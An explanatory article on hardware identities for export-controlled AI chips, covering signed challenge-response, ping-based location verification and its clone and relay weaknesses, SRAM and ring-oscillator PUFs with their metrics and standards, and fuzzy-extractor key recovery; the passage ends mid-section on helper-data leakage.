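# Physically unclonable functions and fused keys as hardware identities for AI chips

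## Why would an AI chip need an identity of its own?

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Two chips of the same model do the same work at the same speed, so a customer rarely cares which one they use. But a buyer of second-hand hardware may want to know that a chip is genuine, and a regulator may want to know that a chip sold to a data centre in Tokyo is still there. Both need the chip to have a hardware identity, which is a secret or physical property, bound to one chip, that lets a distant party tell it from all others.

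The demand for chip identities comes mostly from export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, though any such figure relies on guesses about undetected cases. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that when investigators uncover a scheme, they piece it together from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips have gone.

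### Why a serial number is not enough

Chips and servers already have serial numbers, but printed ones can be removed. US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro sent Nvidia-based servers to China and left non-working replicas for inspectors to find. The Justice Department claims that cameras filmed two people using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas, which later also fooled auditors from the US Department of Commerce (Fortune, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Ting-Wei Sun has since pleaded guilty, while the Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

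Checking a chip's identity over a network is harder than inspecting the chip in person. Software can read a serial number from the chip's memory and send it to whoever asks, but anyone who has seen the number can send it from any other computer. Making the number longer doesn't help, and neither does keeping it secret, because sending it for the first check reveals it.

### Proving that a chip holds a key

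The distant party needs proof that the chip holds a secret, without the secret ever leaving the chip. Public-key cryptography provides this. The chip has two large, mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which stays inside, and a public key, which anyone may know. The chip uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits that message and no other. Nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public key or from many old signatures.

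A check then runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks a long random number that it has never used before, the challenge, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The verifier tests the signature against the challenge and the chip's public key.

Each challenge has to be new, or an eavesdropper could replay an earlier answer. It also has to be unpredictable, or the owner could have the chip sign future challenges in advance and send the stored answers after moving the chip elsewhere.

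The verifier must still know which public keys belong to real chips, because an owner can generate any number of key pairs on a laptop. The chip's maker therefore issues a certificate, a short statement that a given public key belongs to a given chip, and signs it with the maker's own private key. The verifier then needs only the maker's public key in advance. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal that lists no author, would have makers issue these certificates during manufacturing and store them in a security module on the chip. Anyone can copy a certificate, but it is useless without the matching private key.

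The exchange proves only that something with access to the private key just answered this challenge. To conclude that it was the chip, the verifier must also assume that the key has never left the chip.

A die is the single piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuit, before it is packaged. A foundry is a factory that makes dies to another firm's design, as TSMC in Taiwan does for Nvidia. The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds the identity key, and everything else relies on it to work correctly. Software elsewhere on the chip may request a signature from it but should not be able to read the key. An attestation is a statement signed by the chip about its identity and its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already produce one.

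### Two sources for the key

No foundry can make two transistors exactly alike. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on this random manufacturing variation, so the same circuit design produces a different pattern of bits on each die. The chip can rebuild a private key from this pattern whenever it needs one, and nobody has to choose the key, carry it into the factory or write it into the chip. However, temperature, supply voltage and age all affect how transistors behave, so some bits change from one reading to the next, while a signing key must be correct in every bit. "Unclonable" describes the designers' aim, which a particular PUF may not achieve.

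A fused key is a number that the maker, or the chip itself, writes once into permanent on-chip memory, called one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, during production or test. Each bit is a microscopic fuse or antifuse. A pulse of current permanently breaks the connection in a fuse, and a pulse of voltage permanently creates one in an antifuse. Reading a fused key is much simpler than reading a PUF, because the bits are meant to stay the same for the life of the chip. But the secret remains in the silicon even with the power off, and an attacker with the right instruments may try to find it. If a machine in the factory generated the key, at least one other device has also held a copy.

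### Timing the answer

The main use now under discussion for such an identity is ping-based location verification. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares ways of finding out where a chip is. It rates a ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads, as the most robust and feasible, but warns that the system's shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention.

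The mechanism adds a stopwatch to the challenge. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends the challenge and measures the time until the signed answer arrives. The signal has to travel out and back, and it can't travel faster than its medium allows, so

distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) / 2.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance.

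A worked case comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne on which the unsigned proposal of the same title builds, places a landmark in Osaka and uses measured delays between data centres. A chip in Tokyo answers after a round trip of 9.33 milliseconds:

(200 km/ms × 9.33 ms) / 2 = 933 km.

Almost all of China lies outside that circle, so the measurement is consistent with the owner's account. If someone had resold the chip to a firm in Shanghai, the round trip would take 48.48 milliseconds, meaning the chip could be up to 4,848 km away. The chip could then be in China, though the measurement wouldn't prove it, and IAPS treats that possibility as grounds for an investigation.

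The bound is loose. Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka, but cables wind, routers delay traffic, and any time the chip spends computing the signature also counts as distance. Since congestion can only add time, the unsigned proposal has each landmark take about twenty measurements and keep the shortest. Using several landmarks narrows the area to the overlap of their circles. An owner who deliberately delays the answers gains little, because the circle grows and the regulator can assume the worst. Speeding up the answers is harder, but the fibre figure is not an absolute limit, because radio and laser links through air or space run at close to 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the Tokyo chip's 9.33 milliseconds would allow 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai. IAPS expects that a bound this cautious would often fail to clear honest chips, perhaps more than half the time.

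Avellar and Grunewald note that the check works only once a data centre has installed and connected the chip, so before then a chip can be moved anywhere undetected.

This arithmetic locates the chip only if no other device can sign with its key. Suppose the owner of the Tokyo chip extracts its private key from the hardware, loads the key and a copy of the certificate onto a cheap computer in Tokyo, and ships the chip to Shanghai. When Osaka sends its challenge, the answer comes back in 9.33 milliseconds with a valid signature and a genuine certificate, and the formula gives 933 km. The measurement has located the key, but the chip is in Shanghai. The computer in Tokyo is a clone, a second device that answers as the original chip would.

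An owner who has not extracted a chip's key can fake its location only by relaying challenges to it. A box in Tokyo would have to pass the challenge to the real chip in Shanghai and wait for it to sign, which Rajaraman and colleagues estimate adds about 10 microseconds of round trip per kilometre of fibre. Over the roughly 1,750 km between the cities, the relay adds at least 17 milliseconds, raising the verifier's upper bound on the chip's distance above 2,600 km. A relay can still go undetected if its delay fits within the time the verifier allows for slow but honest answers, and each millisecond allowed permits about 100 km of relaying. A clone holding the extracted key could sign in Tokyo without any relay delay, so more precise timing or a denser network of landmarks would not expose it.

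Proposals of this kind therefore repeatedly stress the need to protect the chip's key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes it a condition of success that chips contain private keys their owners cannot read. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), location checks require only that a chip can reliably attest to its identity, and stronger physical protection of the identity key would make them much more trustworthy than checks that rely on existing chips.

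### When the owner is the attacker

Most security hardware works on its owner's behalf. A bank card's holder and the bank both want the key inside the card to stay secret. The holder of an export-controlled chip may have the opposite interest, because they would profit from copying its key. Rajaraman and colleagues assume that such an owner controls the host computer's software, the network, the power supply and the physical surroundings, and can record, delay, drop or relay any message. They also assume that a licensed carrier or another neutral company, rather than the owner, runs the mobile network cell that times the chip's answers. Finally, they assume that the chip's package resists tampering, which is the main point in dispute for an identity key.

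The amount of resistance a chip needs depends on its owner. IAPS borrows a three-level scale. Minimally adversarial owners, such as US technology companies, would spend little on an attack and greatly fear being caught. Covertly adversarial owners, such as international shell companies, would spend a good deal but still want to avoid being caught. Openly adversarial owners, such as rogue states and their intelligence agencies, would spend very heavily and don't care who finds out. An intelligence agency can hire specialists, equip a laboratory and ruin a batch of chips for practice, and it can take its time because it owns the chips.

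The security features of existing chips largely address a different threat, that of cloud customers who rent chips in someone else's data centre and want to keep their data and models from the operator. The operator has physical access, but it is usually a business with contracts and a reputation, and customers mostly fear a dishonest administrator or an intruder working through software. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that current location schemes take their keys from Nvidia's Confidential Compute, a product for this market that Nvidia did not design to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access. The paper treats this weakness as serious enough to propose recognising GPUs by small differences in behaviour instead of by a key. A chip can therefore be secure enough for a bank renting cloud capacity but still provide unreliable evidence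 when its owner wants to deceive.

The key doesn't have to be impossible to extract. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worth having if it makes evasion more expensive. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler with ten thousand chips has to extract ten thousand keys, and extracting each one is worthwhile only if it costs less than the smuggler gains by hiding that chip. If one secret or one stolen file opens them all, the smuggler can spread the cost of getting it across all ten thousand chips.

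### Four tests

A PUF, a fused key or any other candidate for a hardware identity has to pass four tests.

The first requirement is uniqueness. No two chips in a production run of millions may share an identity, and knowing one chip's secret must not help anyone guess another's.

A chip's identity has to stay the same whether the chip is hot or cold, and after years of heavy use. Otherwise, a regulator will end up investigating honest owners whose chips never moved.

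Resistance to copying and extraction depends on how much money, time and skill an attacker needs to extract one key or build one working clone. It also depends on how many chips the attacker destroys in the process and whether the next chip is easier to attack.

The last test is whether whoever made or recorded the secret can be trusted. If a machine on the production line generated the keys and kept a list, someone who steals the list gets the keys without having to extract them from the chips in a laboratory. A PUF removes the need for a list of private keys, but somebody still has to record each chip's public key at the start and vouch that it came from a genuine die.

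## How does manufacturing variation give each die its own bits?

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. It starts to conduct when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes a level called the threshold voltage. Even transistors designed with the same dimensions leave the factory with slightly different thresholds, and a PUF turns these differences into bits.

*Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) lists random dopant fluctuation and line-edge roughness among the causes of manufacturing variation. Dopants are foreign atoms that manufacturers add to silicon to change how it conducts. They land at random, so if a transistor's conducting channel holds 100 of them on average, chance alone makes the number vary by about 10 from one transistor to the next. Line-edge roughness is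 unevenness in the edges of the printed shapes, which matters once the shapes are very small.

Most AI chips use FinFETs, transistors whose current runs through a thin upright fin of silicon with the gate wrapped around three sides. The fin is only a few dozen atoms wide and contains few dopants, so its dimensions matter more to the threshold voltage. That voltage depends on the fin's width and height, the length of the channel, and the thickness of the insulating oxide between fin and gate. It also depends on the gate's work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of the gate metal. The metal consists of tiny crystal grains, and the work function varies with each grain's orientation.

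Some of this variation is not useful because it affects a whole wafer (the disc of silicon from which the factory cuts the dies) or one region of it, so dies from the same spot on different wafers may share it. PUF circuits therefore compare two identically drawn parts placed side by side. Variation that shifts both parts equally cancels out, leaving a difference that is mostly local and random. Small transistors are better for this because the typical mismatch between two neighbours is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the gate area.

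### A memory cell at power-up

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the fast memory that processors use for caches and registers, and its cells contain some of the smallest transistors on a chip. A standard SRAM cell has six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that output 0 when their input is 1 and 1 when it is 0. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the cell has two stable states. Either the left inverter outputs 1 and the right outputs 0, or the reverse. The other two transistors connect the cell to the wires that read and write it.

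A program normally writes a value into an SRAM cell before reading it. An SRAM PUF instead reads the value the cell takes by itself at power-on. *Anti-Counterfeiting with Hardware Intrinsic Security* (van der Leest and Tuyls) describes this process, which amounts to a race.

1. With the power off, both nodes are at zero volts.
2. When the supply voltage rises, each inverter has a low input, so its upper transistor starts to conduct and both nodes charge together.
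3. Suppose that the left inverter's upper transistor switches on slightly earlier. The left node then charges a little faster.
4. The rising voltage on the left begins to close the right inverter's upper transistor and open its lower one, which drains the right node.
5. As the right node falls, the left inverter pulls its own node up harder. The lead grows until the left node is at full voltage and the right node is at zero.

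In a simple model, a cell gives a 1 if m + e > 0 and a 0 otherwise, where m is the cell's mismatch, which manufacturing fixes once, and e is the electrical noise, which is new at every power-up. In a strongly skewed cell, the mismatch far exceeds the noise. If m is three times the typical size of e, the cell starts in the same state about 99.9% of the time. In a weakly skewed cell, m is close to zero, so the starting state is closer to random. *Estimation during Design Phases of Suitable SRAM Cells for PUF Applications* (Alheyasat, Torrens and colleagues, 2024) derives metrics from the cell's mismatch that chip designers can use to estimate the share of dependable cells before they build anything.

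### Comparing ring oscillators

The other common circuit measures how fast a signal travels around a loop of an odd number of inverters. The signal comes back inverted after each lap, so the loop oscillates with frequency 1/(2T), where T is the time for one lap. Variation in the transistors and wires makes T slightly different in each copy of the loop, and a counter can measure the difference by counting each copy's oscillations over a fixed period.

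In *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (2002), Gassend, Clarke and colleagues tested the idea on FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can configure after buying them. They put eight loops in the same positions on each chip and found enough variation to tell the chips apart. Temperature also changes a loop's speed, and a shift of 25 °C is enough to matter. But it affects all loops on a chip in nearly the same way, so they used ratios between the loops' frequencies instead of absolute frequencies. They expected even the ratios to fail for changes of around 100 °C.

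Later designs mostly produce one bit from each comparison, which is 1 if the first oscillator is faster and 0 if the second is. In *PUFs*, Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues tested a version with 256 oscillators, which allows 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 comparisons. The resulting bits are not all independent, because if oscillator A is faster than B, and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C. All the comparisons together reveal only the order of the 256 frequencies. There are 256! possible orders, or about 2 to the power 1,684, so the circuit can supply at most 1,684 bits of unpredictability.

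A ring oscillator takes more space and power per bit than a memory cell, but its counters also measure the frequency gap between two oscillators, and a wide gap rarely reverses. Partly for this reason, Yu, Sowell and colleagues chose oscillators over SRAM in *Performance Metrics and Empirical Results of a PUF Cryptographic Key Generation ASIC*. Their circuit adds up the differences of several pairs before setting each bit, so that one nearly tied pair has less influence.

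### From a laser token to silicon

The first PUF was a small token of clear epoxy filled with tiny glass spheres, which Pappu (2000) described in *Physical One-Way Functions*, a doctoral dissertation at MIT. A laser shining through the token produces a speckle pattern, which a computer reduces to a string of bits. According to MIT News, the positions of the spheres hold around a trillion bits of information. Scientific American reported that moving a single sphere by less than a micron changes about half the bits of the key. Armknecht, Maes and colleagues note in *A Formal Foundation for the Security Features of Physical Functions* that some anti-counterfeiting schemes had used the same principle earlier, and that the token was impractical because the laser has to hit it at very nearly the same angle each time.

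Gassend and colleagues moved both the random structure and the measuring circuit onto the chip. They called the result a "physical random function" but abbreviated it PUF, for physical unclonable function, because PUF was easier to pronounce and avoided confusion with pseudo-random functions. In 2007, Guajardo and colleagues at Philips, and Holcomb and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts, described the SRAM version, which uses ordinary memory and needs no special circuit. Philips spun its work out as Intrinsic ID, where van der Leest and Tuyls wrote their paper. The chip-design firm Synopsys bought Intrinsic ID in 2024.

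The ring-oscillator and SRAM circuits above mostly serve as key-generating PUFs, whose few outputs become a key. These outputs must stay secret inside the chip, because anyone who could query every address of an SRAM PUF could soon record all its answers. A challenge-response PUF gives a different answer to each of very many inputs, more than anyone could record. A verifier measures some of these input-answer pairs at the start and later uses each one only once. Gassend and colleagues had this use in mind, but attackers have since learned to predict the answers of the best-known type, the arbiter PUF, from a sample of its earlier answers. Much of the literature calls the key-generating type "weak" and the challenge-response type "strong". ISO/IEC (2020), the first part of the international standard 20897 on PUFs, rejects both words as misleading and uses "confined" and "extensive".

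### Measuring a PUF

Four numbers describe how well a key-generating PUF works. All of them start from strings of n bits, one string for each reading.

The distance between two strings is the share of positions in which they differ:

distance = (number of differing bits) / n.

Ideally, two different chips differ in 50% of their bits. The ideal is not 100% because if one chip's bits were always the opposite of another's, anyone who read one chip would know the bits of both. A later reading of the same chip should ideally match its enrolled reading exactly, and the measured percentage of bits that differ is the bit error rate.

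Bias is the share of ones in a reading, ideally 50%. Min-entropy measures how hard a bit is to guess. If a given position holds a 1 on a share p of all chips, an attacker does best by guessing the commoner value, so

min-entropy = −log₂ max(p, 1 − p).

This gives 1 bit for a position that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 0 bits for a position that is the same on every chip. *Long-term continuous assessment of SRAM PUF and source of random numbers* (2020) averages this value over all positions, assuming the bits are independent.

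Here is an example with two chips and three readings of ten bits each.

| Reading | Bits | Share of ones |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A, enrolled | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 | 50% |
| Chip A, later | 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 60% |
| Chip B, enrolled | 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 40% |

Chip A's two readings differ only in the sixth bit, so the bit error rate is 10%. The enrolled readings of A and B differ in five positions, a distance of 50%. The later reading is one bit away from A's enrolled reading and four from B's, so someone who didn't know its source could conclude that it almost certainly came from A. With only ten bits, this comparison would often misidentify chips in a large population, which is why real PUFs use hundreds or thousands of bits.

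The min-entropy formula is unreliable with only two chips. The chips disagree in five positions, which count as 1 bit each, and agree in five, which count as 0, so the average is 0.5. Two perfectly random chips would also score 0.5 on average, three would score about 0.44, and ten about 0.70, because in a small sample one value nearly always appears more often than the other by chance. A credible estimate needs a hundred chips or more.

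### What real chips show

Armknecht and colleagues report early measurements by Guajardo's group, in which two power-ups of the same SRAM differed in 3.57% of bits under normal conditions and up to 12% under large changes in the environment. Two different memories differed in 49.97% of bits. If mismatch and noise both follow bell curves, an error rate of 3.57% means that the typical mismatch is about 13 times the typical noise. Most cells are therefore strongly skewed, and only a small minority cause the errors. The difference between chips can be smaller, and Holcomb's group found roughly 40% in common memory designs.

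The fairest comparison of circuits comes from Katzenbeisser and colleagues, who put five types of PUF on the same chip and tested 96 copies, made by TSMC in a 65-nanometre process. They tested the chips from −40 °C to +85 °C and with the supply voltage 10% above and below normal. SRAM and ring-oscillator PUFs had error rates below 10% throughout. Different chips' responses differed in close to 50% of their bits, and had about as many ones as zeros. PUFs made from two other kinds of memory element, flip-flops and latches, did worse. Their share of ones changed with temperature, and Katzenbeisser and colleagues advise against using them where an attacker can cool the chip, as the owner of an AI chip easily can.

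They also used a stricter test of min-entropy, which assumes that the attacker already knows some related bits. For a memory cell, these are the values of its four nearest neighbours. For a comparison between two oscillators, they are the results of comparing one of the two with oscillators near the other. SRAM did well, but the ring oscillators had low min-entropy, so an attacker could guess some of their bits with high probability. One would expect this from bits that only encode an order, because an oscillator that was slower in four comparisons will probably be slower in the fifth. The weakness comes more from using overlapping pairs than from ring oscillators themselves. Yu and colleagues, most of whom worked for the PUF vendor Verayo, found that an average of 50.003% of the bits from their summed design were ones, and its output passed standard tests of randomness.

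The distance between chips can look nearly ideal even when their bits are easier to guess than they should be. *PUF for the Commons* (2023) measured the SRAM of hundreds of small devices and found 59.6% ones, with a min-entropy of about 0.749 bits per cell. If every cell had that same bias, two chips would still differ in 2 × 0.596 × 0.404 = 48% of positions, close to the ideal 50%, despite losing a quarter of the unpredictability. A designer who knows about the shortfall can make up for it with more cells, which are cheap in SRAM. At 0.749 bits per cell, 256 bits of unpredictability take at least 342 cells, before any allowance for error correction. The danger is that a designer assumes a full bit per cell and uses too few.

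The results in *DUFT* (2026) look much worse, at only 0.41 and 0.45 bits for two widely used types of SRAM. The paper attributes this to a poor sample of chips with variations in common, but the size of the sample may matter even more. One of the two set-ups had three memory chips, and three perfect ones would average 0.44 by the usual formula. A separate test, which looks for patterns along the string of bits instead of comparing chips, gave 0.50 and 0.38, so the memories may really be less random than an ideal PUF. However, that test is deliberately pessimistic because it takes the lowest of several estimates.

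All these chips are several generations older than current AI processors. The physics suggests that smaller transistors will vary at least as much relative to their size, but it does not predict the error rate or bias of a particular SRAM design on a FinFET process, so a regulator who wanted to rely on a PUF in an AI chip would need measurements from that chip.

### What the standard asks for

The first part of ISO/IEC 20897 sets out six requirements that a buyer can request. Three concern the output: steadiness (the same chip gives the same bits), randomness and uniqueness. The other three are tamper-resistance, physical unclonability and mathematical unclonability, which means that nobody can predict the PUF's answers with a model. An earlier draft had separate requirements for "diffuseness" and "unpredictability", but these turned out to be redundant and became the single requirement of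 randomness (Bruneau, Danger and colleagues, 2019, *Development of the Unified Security Requirements of PUFs During the Standardization Process*).

The second part, ISO/IEC (2022), describes the tests. An evaluator inspects the reasoning behind the design and compares statistics from a batch of PUFs with specified thresholds. The buyer is expected to specify the requirements, and the vendor to run the evaluation and report the results. The standard also states that not every requirement is measurable. Steadiness and uniqueness can be measured with the distances above, but no statistic on the output bits can establish that a chip resists tampering. A vendor's statement that its PUF meets ISO/IEC 20897 is hard to interpret without the thresholds, the number of chips and the test conditions. For an export-controlled chip, a regulator would presumably want someone other than the vendor to do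 the testing.

### What "unclonable" means

Gassend and colleagues call a PUF "manufacturer resistant" if it is technically impossible to produce two identical ones with realistic resources. The foundry has the design files, the masks and the machines, but it cannot choose where each irregularity falls. It could only make and measure enormous numbers of dies in the hope of finding a match. Foundries have a strong commercial reason to eliminate random variation, because it limits how small and fast they can make circuits, but they have not managed to do so.

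Armknecht and colleagues turned this into a definition. Even a genuine chip sometimes fails to reproduce its enrolled output, so a copy cannot fairly be held to a higher standard. Let ρ be the probability that the original reproduces its output after error correction. A second chip counts as a δ-clone if

probability that the second chip gives the original's output ≥ δ × ρ.

With δ = 1, the copy is as good as the original, and with δ = 0.1, it succeeds about a tenth as often. A PUF design is (γ, δ, q)-cloning-resistant if an adversary who makes at most q chips has a probability of at most γ of producing a δ-clone.

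The definition covers two goals. In selective cloning, the adversary has to match a particular existing chip, as a smuggler would. In existential cloning, the adversary only has to produce two chips that match each other. This is easier, and might suit a dishonest factory that wanted to sell one chip and keep the other.

Armknecht and colleagues calculate the odds that an honest factory makes two matching chips by accident. They assume an SRAM PUF with 255 bits, a pessimistic distance of 40% between chips, a 12% error rate, and error correction that can repair 59 wrong bits. The probability that two chips differ in 50 bits or fewer is 2.66 × 10⁻¹², and even then the second chip would reproduce the first one's output only 11% of the time. A production run of a million chips contains about 500 billion pairs, so roughly one pair should be this close. In practice, a key draws on several blocks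 of this size, all of which would have to match, and a distance closer to 50% makes a match far less likely still. Designers can therefore avoid accidental matches by using enough bits.

No comparable calculation exists for a malicious manufacturer, who might adjust the process to make certain outcomes more likely. Armknecht and colleagues say that the manufacturer's technical options are too hard to enumerate, and suggest rating a PUF by the effort the best known attack requires, as cryptographers do with ciphers. The claim that not even the maker can deliberately produce a second chip with the same bits is therefore unproven and rests on the limits of known manufacturing techniques.

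The definition also covers only physical copies. Armknecht and colleagues explicitly exclude mathematical clones, which are software or other hardware that gives the same answers without the same transistors. An SRAM PUF's bits appear inside the chip at every power-up, and the PUF can count as "unclonable" even if an attacker can read them there. An attacker who read them could work out the private key and load it onto the cheap computer in Tokyo, which would then pass every check without containing a PUF.

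## How is an exact key made from bits that change at every power-up?

An SRAM PUF produces nearly, but not exactly, the same bits each time the chip starts. If the chip rebuilds its private key with even one wrong bit, its signatures no longer match the maker's certificate, and a verifier can't tell it from an impostor. Korenda, Afghah and colleagues point out that a verifier who only compares PUF readings can tolerate error rates of up to about 10%, whereas most encryption protocols can't tolerate a single wrong key bit (*A Proof of Concept SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) Key Generation Mechanism*, 2019).

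To recover the exact key, the chip needs a stored hint that shows which bits are wrong without revealing the key. Restarting the chip until every bit is correct would take too long. At the 3.57% error rate that Guajardo's group measured under normal conditions, all 256 bits of a reading would be correct about once in 11,000 power-ups. The chip can't search for the errors either, because typically about nine bits would be wrong, and there are around 10¹⁶ ways to pick nine positions out of 256.

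### The fuzzy extractor

Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008) gave this problem its standard form in *Fuzzy Extractors*, with fingerprints and long pass-phrases in mind as well as hardware. A fuzzy extractor has two procedures. "Generate" runs once, at enrolment, and turns a reading into a key and some helper data. "Reproduce" runs at every later start and recovers the same key from a new reading and the helper data, as long as the new reading differs from the enrolled one in no more than a set number of positions. The helper data is public, but even someone who has read it should find the key almost impossible to distinguish from a random string.

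The usual construction relies on an error-correcting code, a set of agreed bit strings, called codewords, that all differ from each other in many positions. If a few bits of a codeword flip, the nearest codeword is still the original. The simplest example is a repetition code, which at length seven has only the codewords 0000000 and 1111111. A decoder corrects up to three errors by taking a majority vote.

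A PUF reading R is not a codeword, so the chip stores the difference between the two. The symbol ⊕ (exclusive or, or XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. At enrolment:

1. The chip reads its PUF and gets R.
2. It picks a codeword C at random.
3. It stores the helper data W = R ⊕ C.
4. It hashes R, meaning that it scrambles and compresses R with a fixed function, to get the key K. It then erases R, C and K.

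At every later start:

1. The chip reads its PUF again and gets R′, which differs from R in a few places.
2. It computes W ⊕ R′. This is the codeword C with an error wherever the PUF has changed.
3. It decodes the result to the nearest codeword, C.
4. It computes W ⊕ C, which is R, and hashes it to get K.

With seven cells and the repetition code, the procedure looks like this:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
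| Enrolled reading R | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Random codeword C | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Helper data W = R ⊕ C | 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Later reading R′ (fourth bit wrong) | 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 |
| W ⊕ R′ | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 |
| Nearest codeword C | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Recovered reading W ⊕ C | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 |

Someone who sees W knows that R is either 0100110 or its opposite, 1011001, because there are only two codewords. If each cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, both candidates are equally likely. Seven cells therefore yield one secret bit, and the error correction uses up the other six bits of unpredictability.

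The correction has to come before the hash, because one flipped bit at the input of a hash function changes many bits at its output (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2025, *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor*). Instead of R, some designs hash the random message that selected C. The choice makes no difference in normal use, but it matters when someone edits the helper data.

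### From K to a signing key

K is a string of random-looking bits. One way the chip can use it is as the seed for a fixed procedure that generates the same private and public key every time. The maker certifies the public key at enrolment. The private key exists only while the chip is using it.

The chip can also use K to encrypt, or "wrap", another key and store the result in ordinary flash memory. Pham and colleagues do this for small batteryless sensors, which would otherwise store their network's shared key unencrypted. Wrapping is more flexible than seeding a key pair from K, because the chip can unwrap its identity key, enrol its PUF again and rewrap the same key without a new certificate. But if a machine in the factory generated the wrapped key, someone could again steal a list of keys, however good the PUF is. An AI chip that has to prove its identity to a regulator should therefore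 either seed its key pair from K or wrap a key that it generated itself.

### A worked example

Suppose 15% of the cells give the wrong value at a typical later reading, which is a cautious figure for most SRAM and the one PUF vendors often quote. The design uses two codes, one inside the other.

The outer code is BCH(255,131), a Bose-Chaudhuri-Hocquenghem code. It encodes a 131-bit message as a 255-bit codeword. Any two codewords differ in at least 37 positions, so a decoder can correct up to 18 errors. At enrolment, the chip picks a random 131-bit message, encodes it, and repeats each bit of the result seven times. The final codeword C has 255 × 7 = 1,785 bits, so the PUF needs 1,785 cells, or about 223 bytes of SRAM.

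At a later start, the chip first takes a majority vote in each group of seven. The vote goes wrong if four or more of the seven cells are wrong:

35 × 0.15⁴ × 0.85³ + 21 × 0.15⁵ × 0.85² + 7 × 0.15⁶ × 0.85 + 0.15⁷ = 0.0121.

The repetition code has reduced the error rate from 15% to 1.21%. Among 255 votes, about three will be wrong on average, and the BCH decoder fails only if 19 or more are. Under a binomial distribution, the probability of that is 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one start in 1.8 billion. A data centre that restarted 100,000 such chips every day would have one failure in about fifty years.

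Neither code would be practical alone. With 15% errors, a 255-bit reading has about 38 wrong bits, far more than the BCH code can correct. A repetition code would need to repeat each bit about 69 times to be as reliable as the two codes together, which takes some 9,000 cells for the same 131 bits.

How often the design fails depends heavily on the error rate. Schrijen and van der Leest, in *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives*, tested seven types of SRAM that they had enrolled at 20 °C. On average, 3% to 5% of bits were wrong at that temperature, and 6% to 15% at −40 °C or +80 °C. Changing the supply voltage by 10% made almost no difference. The worst single memory had 20.5% wrong bits at +80 °C, compared with an average of 10.5% for its type. At that rate, the design above would fail about once in 370 starts. A designer therefore has to plan for the worst chip in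 a large batch, at the worst temperature, and near the end of its life, because ageing also causes errors.

The calculation also treats every error as independent, but the same weakly skewed cells cause errors repeatedly. A chip with unusually many of these cells will fail much more often than average, and restarting it may not help. A regulator could mistake such a chip for one that its owner had tampered with.

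### Fewer errors to correct

The number of cells needed per reliable bit rises quickly with the error rate. Bhargava and Mai, in *A High Reliability PUF Using Hot Carrier Injection Based Response Reinforcement*, cite a BCH design that needs 26.7 cells per reliable bit at a 15% error rate and 3.68 at 6%. The example above uses 1,785 cells for 131 bits, or 13.6 cells per bit.

Leaving out unstable cells reduces the errors. Korenda and colleagues switched SRAM chips off and on repeatedly and dropped every cell whose value changed. The error rate fell from 3–5% to below 0.1% after 25 cycles and to 0.01% after 1,000. At 0.01%, a 256-bit reading would still contain an error about once in 40 starts, so an error-correcting code is still needed. Pham and colleagues restart each device up to 300 times and choose 128 stable cells out of 1,216, preferring those with stable neighbours. They correct single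 errors with a Hamming code, hash the result to 256 bits and split it into two keys. However, 128 cells supply at most 128 bits of unpredictability, and hashing doesn't add any, so the two keys together are much weaker than 256 random bits.

Bhargava and Mai strengthen the cells instead. Their PUF consists of sense amplifiers, small circuits that, like SRAM cells, settle into one of two states. Each circuit detects the state it tends to settle into, then applies about 3 volts to one of its own transistors. This traps electrons in the transistor's insulating layer and permanently increases the mismatch. After 125 seconds of this, each of the 1,600 circuits on every test chip produced the same bit from −20 °C to +85 °C and with the supply voltage 20% above or below normal.

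### What the helper data reveals

In the worked example, W is 1,785 bits long, but the random message behind C has only 131. Helper data can therefore reveal up to n − k = 1,785 − 131 = 1,654 bits of information about R, where n is the length of the codeword and k the length of the message. Dodis and colleagues proved the corresponding guarantee. If the reading has m bits of min-entropy, then for someone who has seen W,

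remaining min-entropy ≥ m − (n − k).

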